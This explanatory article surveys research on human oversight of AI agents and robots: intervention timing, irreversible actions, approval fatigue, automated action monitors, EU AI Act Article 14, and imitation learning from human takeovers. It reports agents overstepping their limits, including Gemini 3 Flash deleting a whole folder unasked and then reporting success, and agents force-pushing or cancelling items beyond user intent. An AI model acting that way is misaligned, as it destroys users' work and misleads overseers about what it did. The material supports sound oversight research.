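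The researchers then built the predictor into the agent, so that it asked only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings on six questions about usefulness, effort and control averaged 36.8% better than those for the old version. Only four of them had used the old version, so the comparison is mostly between different people, and the researchers did not assign them to the two versions at random.

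The test included only 37 interventions, so the true share that the model catches could plausibly be from about 11% to 37%. The four styles come from 20 people aged 20 to 30, nearly all of them regular AI users, and the researchers set the algorithm to find four groups. A larger study might find three styles, or find that the same person is hands-off when browsing and hands-on when paying. The records also show when people did step in, which is not always when they should have, so a model trained on them will learn to stay silent where people tend to miss mistakes.

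### Errors that agents fix by themselves

Some interventions are unnecessary because the agent would have recovered anyway. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that use websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and researchers checked every one. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake and went back to the airline's page.

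The agents fixed 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without help. They fixed 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, but different agents did the desktop and web tasks, so the websites may not be the cause of the gap. Among the three desktop agents, the share fixed ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 steps.

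The first term in the cost rule should therefore count only errors that would persist. If the agent would correct half of the wrong orders in the earlier example before they cost anything, the 2% becomes 1% and the question is worth 25 dollars. A person who sees an agent make a harmless mistake can reasonably give it two or three more steps to recover.

Waiting much longer is harder to defend. Nearly half of the errors never went away, and runs in which the agent fixed only some of its errors succeeded 18% of the time, no better than runs in which it fixed none. Duan and colleagues also built a predictor of which errors would persist. It caught between 59% and 75% of these errors, depending on the agent, and about 70% of its warnings were right. But they worked from recordings and never intervened, so they could not test whether acting on the warnings would have improved the results.

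Intervening can also derail an agent that was doing fine. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), an AI critic watched other agents and, when it predicted failure, either undid their last action or warned them. Given a failing case and a successful one, the critic ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38% when the critic could undo its actions.

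The explanation is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful tasks that intervention ruins. The change in the success rate is

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervention rescued 12% of failures and ruined 56% of successes, so it could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. That agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test intervention raised its success rate by a modest 2.8 points. People may give better advice than this critic did, which would raise *r* and lower *d*, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

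An attempt is also harder to judge while it is under way. In Teo, Jain and colleagues' *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models acting as teachers monitored a weaker model as it worked through problems. They stepped in on 90% of problems when the reasoning appeared bit by bit, but on 54% when they were shown the whole attempt and whether the answer was right. People given the same job on a set of brain teasers stepped in later and less often than the models did.

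### Errors that nobody can undo

The case for waiting assumes that the agent can still correct its mistake. Duan and colleagues did not separate reversible errors, such as typing in the wrong box, from irreversible ones, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger. For irreversible errors, the original 2% still applies, because noticing the mistake one step later does not help.

Agents don't reliably treat such actions differently. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions switched abruptly from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking and reported success. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some agents were asked to cancel an item when more than one matched the request. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it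 acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for every irreversible action, including every email and purchase. Taken literally, this would produce many prompts about trivial messages, most of which the cost rule would let the agent send without asking. When the possible loss is large, however, a fixed requirement to ask is safer than the cost rule, because the rule depends heavily on the estimated chance of error. If the agent estimates a 0.1% chance of a wrong order when the real chance is 2%, it values the question at $2.50 instead of $50 and goes ahead without asking.

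A fixed requirement to ask a person before irreversible actions needs a list of which actions are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read data to R4 for the least recoverable, including anything that sends content to outsiders. An action counts as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By default, the paper's software asks a person about any action that fails this test.

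These lines are hard to draw. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the original list, and most of the others were rated harder to reverse. The classes also did not save people much work. In a replay of 1,209 harmless recorded runs, the software would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

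An action may also become harder to undo over time. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else add legitimate work to it, and then restored the saved copy, which erased both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. Merging the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to choose between overlapping edits. An operator who waits to see whether an agent will recover should therefore check that nobody else has started building on the mistake.

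## Making sure the person can judge and act in time

Asking a person before an irreversible action helps only if that person notices what is wrong and can still prevent it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when conditions become abnormal. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks may be the hardest part of the job.

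### How supervising wears down the supervisor

Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who once ran a plant expertly but has since only watched screens may handle it like a beginner. Instead of bringing the process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, they may overshoot and make the output swing around the target. They also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which makes the job harder.

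Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the current state of the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that knowledge.

Telling operators to watch more closely does not help much. Experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms work better, though somebody then has to notice when an alarm has failed.

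Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the computer's decisions. If the computer is used because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only ask whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge also foresaw that later supervisors of automated plants would not have learned to run them by hand, as the first ones had. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so they may need the most training.

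Developers who supervise coding agents describe similar difficulties. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They did most of their checking afterwards, on code they had not written. One who wanted a very small change, something like a font size, spent quite a while working out how the agent's code worked. The developers felt they had to reread everything after each fix, since the agent might have changed other parts. To save time, some assumed the agent had followed its plan, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

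One developer still read and approved every line of code for serious projects, and others let agents run freely only on prototypes. Interviews with 17 frequent users cannot show how common any of these habits are. Less experienced people would probably find checking an agent's work harder.

People sometimes accept a machine's proposal despite good evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Some of them may not have been paying attention and would have needed an alarm, while others may have trusted the car to brake and would have needed to learn which objects it cannot handle.

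### How long drivers need

Researchers have studied lack of time most closely in cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when those conditions end. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

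In an analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues, cited in the review, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take control, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) covers about 80 metres in the average time and almost 600 metres in the longest study average. Heavy traffic slowed takeovers in an experiment by Körber and colleagues, where young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

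Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take far longer, so a car that allowed only the average response time would leave many drivers without enough warning. Most of the experiments also took place in simulators. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers give a shorter average response time of 1.14 seconds, though the drivers and situations may also have differed from those in the experiments.

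Drivers asked to take over too late tend to overreact, while those asked very early may see nothing wrong, take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in that situation and add a buffer. If it predicts that a driver watching a film will need 5 seconds and the buffer is 3 seconds, it should ask 8 seconds before it reaches its limit. This is still a proposal, and it depends on good predictions for slow drivers, who are the hardest to predict.

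A quick response may not be a safe one. Takeover time does not measure how well the driver understands the scene, so researchers also measure braking, steering and distance from obstacles after the takeover (*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, 2026). In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) imagines a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or may simply be complying. The car could test this by asking which lane is open, but answering would take some of the attention and time that the driver needs for the manoeuvre.

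Bainbridge advised automating the response to failures that unfold within a few seconds. If engineers cannot make the automatic response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When there is slightly more time, operators can gain a few minutes by using responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

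A coding agent can wait at an approval prompt for as long as its user likes, so a slow reaction does no harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous command without this time pressure. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing harmful.

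The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews the agent's actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, hardly more than the check alone.

People also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

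Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result as it made that product the default, so an independent repeat would be useful. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers on real projects may well read more carefully. However, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. Even if the true human rate were three times as high, about 41%, it would be less than half the check's rate on these commands.

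In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of prompts for single actions. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may look at plans more closely because plans come up less often and involve choices they have opinions about. Many of them will have rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach, not because they saw a danger, so the 39% figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

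Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a language model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

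The catch rate changes the result of the cost rule for when an agent should ask. In the earlier example, a question to a manager about an order was worth 50 dollars if the manager caught half of the wrong orders. If the manager did only as well as the testers, it would be worth

0.02 × 5,000 × 0.136 = 13.60 dollars

and at the 5% rate after 50 prompts it would be worth 5 dollars. If five minutes of the manager's time cost 10 dollars, the agent should ask at the first rate but not at the second.

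Asking the manager is worth even less if an automated check screens the orders first. If the check stops 89% of the wrong orders, the expected loss falls from 100 dollars to 11. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%. If the manager refused wrong orders at the same rate, asking them as well would be worth about 57 cents. These figures are only illustrative, because they apply results from paid testers reviewing shell commands to managers reviewing orders.

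### Letting software approve the routine

One response to these results is to stop asking people about routine actions. Claude Code's new default does this, much as Cursor's reviewer does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

1. Actions that only read data go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, where the user can later inspect and reverse them.
2. A language model makes a fast yes-or-no decision about most other actions and leans towards blocking.
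3. If the model flags an action, it examines it again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
4. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision to approve an action. Anthropic found that adding explanations and the results of earlier commands made the check worse at catching unwanted actions.

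On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. But the second look raised the share of unwanted actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured this on only 52 real cases, so the true share with the second look could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In these cases, an agent acting in good faith went further than its user wanted, which is harder to recognise than the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment.

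In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. An attentive user would know whether they had meant to allow that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

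### Designing the work around the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend changing the conditions in which people review. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation weakens the attention, judgement and expertise needed to supervise it. Developers should therefore give the reviewer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

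Some measures slow the reviewer down at important moments. For example, a developer might list the branches that should be deleted before seeing which ones an agent wants to delete, so that any differences stand out. An agent can also finish a whole unit of work and present all the changes at once, which makes it easier to see how they fit together.

A company can also schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and drop output targets that reward fast approval. It can assign approvals to people who don't benefit from saying yes. To maintain reviewers' skills, it can have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, as airlines have pilots occasionally fly by hand.

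Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The method in Anthropic's experiment largely avoids this problem. A company can change the text of a prompt without changing the command that runs, and tell its staff that it sometimes does so. Twenty such tests would distinguish a team that catches half of the dangerous commands from one that catches a seventh, and the company could then use its own team's catch rate in the cost rule.

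One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The example of the developer who reads every line suggests that some people do adapt, but the testers got worse within a single session. There is less evidence that supervising agents erodes skills over months or years. For this claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on an early study of brain activity during essay writing, which is weak evidence about reviewing software commands.

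Their measures also have drawbacks. Timing each person's reviews is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may leave a prompt open for a minute without reading it. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Already, 62% of Claude Code users have either switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. If every prompt required a written justification, more would probably do the same.

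### What each approach gives up

Automating routine approvals means deciding without some of the user's knowledge of what they meant. Users who no longer see ordinary commands also get less practice, so they will find it harder to recognise an unusual one. An automated check also makes the same mistakes for every user, whereas separate reviewers would make different ones. And when the check blocks an action, engineers learn what the check rejects, which may differ from what the user would have refused.

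Reviewing plans does not fully make up for this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a command. The user whose agent deleted the wrong three virtual machines had authorised a deletion, but not of those machines. The prompt for an irreversible step should therefore show the exact target and appear before the agent acts, because asking afterwards only notifies the user of something they can no longer prevent.

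Redesigning the work makes it slower and less convenient, and nobody has yet tested all the measures together. But a company can reserve demanding review for a few decisions and leave the rest to software. Suppose an agent raises 100 prompts a day and its user spends 10 seconds on each, or about 17 minutes. If an automated check handles 97 of them, the user can spend more than five minutes on each of the other three in the same total time. That is long enough to compare the command with the files it would affect. The evidence favours automated checks for routine commands, but human review still helps with the few irreversible ones if the prompt is specific and the company regularly tests whether reviewers catch planted errors.

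### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

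- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or identify measures that the organisation using it should carry out. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

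Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since a person can know about the bias and still approve the fiftieth prompt without checking it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and discusses how hard it is to enforce an awareness requirement. Regulators could more reliably check a measured catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the person catches, but Article 14 does not require one.

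Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, education, credit and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

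Under the Omnibus, these rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes some robots. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though a separate rule covers those that public authorities use. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting Article 14.

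## Recording interventions and training the system to copy them

When an operator takes over a robot arm in time, the intervention saves only that one task unless software records it in enough detail to train the next version of the policy. The simplest way to use the recording is imitation learning, which trains the policy to copy what the person did.

### What a usable record holds

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a mug and misjudges where the handle is. An operator takes over, grasps the mug and hands back control. A usable record of this has seven parts:

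| Part of the record | In the mug example | Loss if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Camera images and joint positions | The policy cannot learn when to act as the person did |
| Action the system proposed | Close the gripper beside the handle | Engineers cannot measure how far the person departed from the plan |
| Action carried out | Move 2 centimetres left, then close | Training has nothing to copy |
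| Who was in control | Policy, then operator, then policy | The policy's mistakes pass for human demonstrations |
| Trigger | The operator touched the controls | Engineers cannot tell a rescue from a call by the robot, or find the moments that led up to it |
| Handback | The operator let go after the grasp | Training includes routine movements from after the rescue |
| Outcome | The mug reached the shelf | Failed rescues count as good examples |

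In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) describe a system for correcting mobile robots. The system stores most of this at every step, 30 times a second. It saves what the robot sensed, the command the policy proposed and the command the robot executed. It also labels each step, or frame, as original demonstration, human takeover, one of the 15 frames before a takeover, or autonomous operation.

Even a complete record does not explain a failure. Gao and colleagues point out that a log entry for a missed grasp records the outcome, not the cause. The robot may have used an outdated estimate of the object's position, chosen a poor grip or moved too late, and engineers need evidence from each component to tell which of these happened.

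The time of each change of control also matters for policies that plan a sequence of movements. Tang and Zhi trained their two-armed robot on sequences of 100 steps, or about 3.3 seconds. A sequence that began one second before a takeover would join one second of the policy's failing movement to 2.3 seconds of the person's rescue, as if one skilled person had done both. Tang and Zhi therefore stored each takeover as a separate recording and kept only those from successful runs.

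### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

Behavioural cloning trains a system on recordings of people doing the task well, without interventions. Its weakness is that skilled people rarely get into trouble. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. When the policy makes a small steering error, the car drifts towards the edge, where the camera images differ from those in training. The policy is then more likely to make another error and take the car even further from what it has learned, a problem known as compounding errors.

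Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the policy's error rate in situations from the human demonstrations, and *T* the number of steps in the task. If each step can cost at most one point, the policy's expected cost exceeds the person's by at most

*T*² × ε

The limit grows with *T*² because the policy has *T* chances to go wrong, each with a probability of about ε, and one error can cause errors in up to *T* steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100 errors, so the policy could in principle be wrong at every step.

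That is a ceiling, and a typical task would go better. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use the program relies on its own last answer, so an error persists until a second error happens to cancel it. The expected number of mistakes is

*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

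which comes to about 29 for the same 1% and 100 steps. If errors did not compound, there would be one.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect human answers in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. A person performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and software records every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
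3. For each of those situations, the person gives the action they would have taken.
4. Engineers add these pairs of situation and action to all the earlier data.
5. They train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the early rounds, the person can also control some randomly chosen steps, so that a poor policy does not waste time in situations a better one would never reach.

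With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about

*u* × *T* × ε

plus a constant that does not grow with the length of the task. Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the person takes over right after it. With *u* = 1, an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this comes to one point, compared with 100 for plain copying. If each error takes five steps to put right, it comes to five.

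The improvement therefore depends on whether a skilled person could recover from an error. A car that drifts within its lane needs a second or two of steering, so *u* is small. If the first error sends the car off a cliff, the car cannot finish the task, so *u* is close to *T* and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain copying's.

The two error rates are also measured in different situations. For DAgger, ε is measured in the situations that the policies reached during training, which are more varied and often harder than those in the demonstrations. If that rate were 3% and *u* were 2, the limit would be six. The theoretical limit also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with *u* × *T*, but robotics projects often stop after three to five.

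*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) later proved that, with the right training score, the error from plain copying need not depend on task length. The score penalises the policy according to how little probability it gave to the person's action, instead of counting each action as right or wrong. But *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that this result suits choices from a fixed set of options, not the continuous movements of a robot. For continuous movements, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with task length, which is much worse than growing with its square. When the physical system is unstable, no training method can avoid this without further interaction. In other cases, sufficiently varied demonstrations can help. The theoretical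 case for learning from interventions is therefore stronger for robots than for software agents, which choose their output from a fixed vocabulary.

### Letting the person choose when to take over

DAgger is awkward for people to use. In its simplest form, the policy drives while a person turns a steering wheel that has no effect, so the person cannot feel whether a correction is working. If control switches at random between the person and the policy, the car seems to respond late, and the person may overcorrect.

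*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), where "HG" stands for human-gated, solved this by letting the person decide when to take over. The policy drives until the person judges that the car is entering an unsafe situation. The person then takes sole control, steers back to safety and hands control back to the policy. The training data consists of the original demonstrations and the person's actions during these recoveries.

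In their test, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All policies started from 10,000 recorded human actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the policy was in control more often, possibly because the apparent delay made people steer badly. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy from plain copying had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The real-car test used only five obstacle layouts, so Kelly and colleagues treat the results as a reason for further testing.

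They also logged how much several copies of the policy disagreed each time a person took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values to set a danger threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from situations above the threshold as when it started from situations below it. Recording the level of disagreement at each takeover can therefore help engineers predict where a policy will fail.

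HG-DAgger relies on a person who notices danger quickly, and Kelly and colleagues advise against using it where people can't do so. It also loses part of DAgger's guarantee, which assumes that a person provides an answer for every situation the policy reaches. If the person overlooks a mistake, HG-DAgger collects no correction for it.

### Giving corrections more weight

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did on its own, including long stretches of good work. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, present a system called Sirius that keeps the good stretches but changes how much each frame counts. It sorts frames into the same four classes that Ai and colleagues later used, and gives each frame the weight

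target share of its class ÷ actual share of its class

Corrections have a target share of one half because they are scarce and come from situations the robot could not handle. The 15 actions before each takeover have a target share of zero, since the person presumably stepped in because of them. Liu and colleagues chose 15 because the robot performed about that many actions in the roughly two seconds their operator took to react. Original demonstrations keep their actual share, and autonomous frames get the rest.

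Take 10,000 frames, of which 600 are corrections, 400 come just before takeovers and 9,000 are autonomous, with no demonstrations for simplicity. The weights are:

- corrections: 0.50 ÷ 0.06 = 8.33
- frames before takeovers: 0 ÷ 0.04 = 0
- autonomous frames: 0.50 ÷ 0.90 = 0.56

Each correction frame counts 15 times as much as an autonomous one. Without this weighting, corrections would make up only 6% of the training data, and the policy would mostly learn to repeat what it already does.

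The ratio rises as corrections become rarer. With 200 corrections, 200 frames before takeovers and 9,600 autonomous frames, each correction would count 48 times as much as an autonomous frame. A few clumsy interventions could then have a large effect on the policy.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks, such as fitting gears onto shafts and packing a coffee pod. Two were in simulation and two on a real robot arm. Its success rate was 8% higher than that of the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm. In the two simulated tasks, removing the special treatment of any class made the policy worse. The success rate was highest when corrections had half the training weight. Giving them more probably made the training data too narrow.

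They also found that when storage was limited to 500 runs, and the software deleted those with the fewest interventions first, the policy performed at least as well as it did with all the data. In one task, that meant keeping about 15% of the recordings. However, each task had only one operator, so the two-second reaction time and the best weights may differ for other people.

### Four rounds of corrections on mobile robots

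Ai and colleagues tested how much repeated corrections can improve a policy on longer tasks. Their main robot has two arms, a movable torso and a wheeled base. The operator holds two small motorised arms that copy the robot's arm movements while the policy is in control. When the operator touches a grip, they take control of the whole robot, with their hands already in about the right position. This helps prevent the sudden jumps that Li and colleagues found when operators took over a robot hand. The operator uses joysticks and buttons to control the base, torso and grippers. Shortly after the operator lets go, the policy makes a new plan from wherever the robot is.

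The researchers chose eight tasks: two in simulation, two on a fixed arm and four household tasks on the mobile robot. For each task, they trained a base policy on 75 to 100 demonstrations. They then compared collecting 100 more demonstrations with collecting four rounds of 25 runs in which a person watched the policy and took over when necessary. After each round, they trained a new policy on the demonstrations and all the takeovers so far, following HG-DAgger. For the mobile robot, training took about seven hours on eight powerful graphics processors.

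| Task | Base policy | With 100 more demonstrations | With four rounds of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries into a bowl (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Open fridge, pick up radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hang a mug (fixed arm) | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Insert a peg (fixed arm) | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Prepare breakfast bowl (mobile) | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Put books in a basket (mobile) | 12% | 52% | 92% |
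| Put popcorn in microwave (mobile) | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turn on a radio (mobile) | 24% | 56% | 96% |
| Average | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

These are the success rates of the policies working alone. Each real-world figure comes from 25 runs, so the true rate behind a 92% result could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. But corrections beat extra demonstrations on all eight tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. Tang and Zhi found the same pattern with a different robot. Ten extra demonstrations per task took nearly four times as much human control as their automatically triggered takeovers, but brought average success to only 56.0%, compared with 80.0% for the takeovers.

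Operators also intervened less as the policy improved. Between the first and fourth rounds, takeovers per run fell by 63.4% and the time operators spent in control fell by 72.0%. The remaining takeovers clustered at difficult points, such as picking up the basket with both hands. Operators still had to watch every run from start to finish, and these figures don't include the time they spent watching.

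Three people with different amounts of experience, one of them a novice, each trained a policy to hang the mug. Over three rounds, the share of time spent in control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one person, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. So the decline did not depend on one skilled operator, although its size varied a good deal.

Updating the policy between rounds improved results further. In the fridge task, four rounds of 25 runs led to 90.0% success, compared with 80.0% when the researchers collected all 100 runs with the unchanged base policy. With the strawberries, the figures were 92.8% and 89.2%. After an update, the operator sees the new policy's mistakes and can correct them, which is the purpose of DAgger.

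In the simulated fridge task, the policy reached 88.0% when trained to copy everything in the records, including its own actions. In the strawberry task, the same training reached only 10.8%, far below the base policy's 53.2%, probably because the policy had learned to repeat its own failures. The label for who was in control is therefore one of the most valuable parts of the record.

Sirius's weighting reached 71.6% and 78.8%, below HG-DAgger on both tasks. The comparison may be unfair to Sirius. Like Liu and colleagues, Ai and colleagues dropped the 15 frames before each takeover, but at 30 frames a second these covered only half a second instead of two, so more of the policy's mistakes may have stayed in the training data. A person chose when to take over in these simulations, but a script with full information about the scene made the corrective movements, so the comparison does not show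 how well each method works when human corrections are clumsy.

### Late and clumsy corrections

In practice, human corrections often come late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the operator takes over just before the crash, the policy learns to swerve away from trees but not to stay on the path, so it will veer off again and need another rescue. In simulated tests, policies trained on delayed interventions generally did worse than those trained on prompt ones.

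Delays can also grow as the system improves, because people trust it to recover from small errors and wait longer. Zhu and colleagues found that people collecting their data sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes noticed a mistake developing but waited to see whether the policy would correct it. Occasionally, those who waited took over too late to prevent a crash.

Dropping a fixed window before each takeover does not solve the problem. If a robot drifts for five seconds before a person takes over, Sirius would drop the last two seconds and keep the first three as acceptable autonomous work, so the policy would keep learning to drift. HG-DAgger would drop all five seconds, which avoids copying the drift but provides no example of preventing it.

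The corrections may be poor. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps, 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers scored the actions with a value function trained separately for each task. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed for a while, and seldom in response to a single bad action. Their corrections scored lower than ordinary demonstrations and did not consistently bring the robot closer to its goal.

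People also corrected the robot towards strategies that differed from its own. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the policy was learning to grasp it from the right. Both can work, but a policy that copies some of each may hesitate between them. The fully trained policy generally chose other actions over the human ones, and the value function scored the policy's actions at least as high as the human ones. The value function may give too low a score to strategies that were rare in its training data, so the human corrections may have been better than their scores indicate.

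Engineers can use the outcome field to filter out the worst examples. Keeping only runs that ended in success, as Tang and Zhi did, removes failed rescues but leaves in slow or roundabout ones that worked. Engineers can also ask operators to mark corrections they regret, or replay a sample before training, though both take up time that automation was supposed to save.

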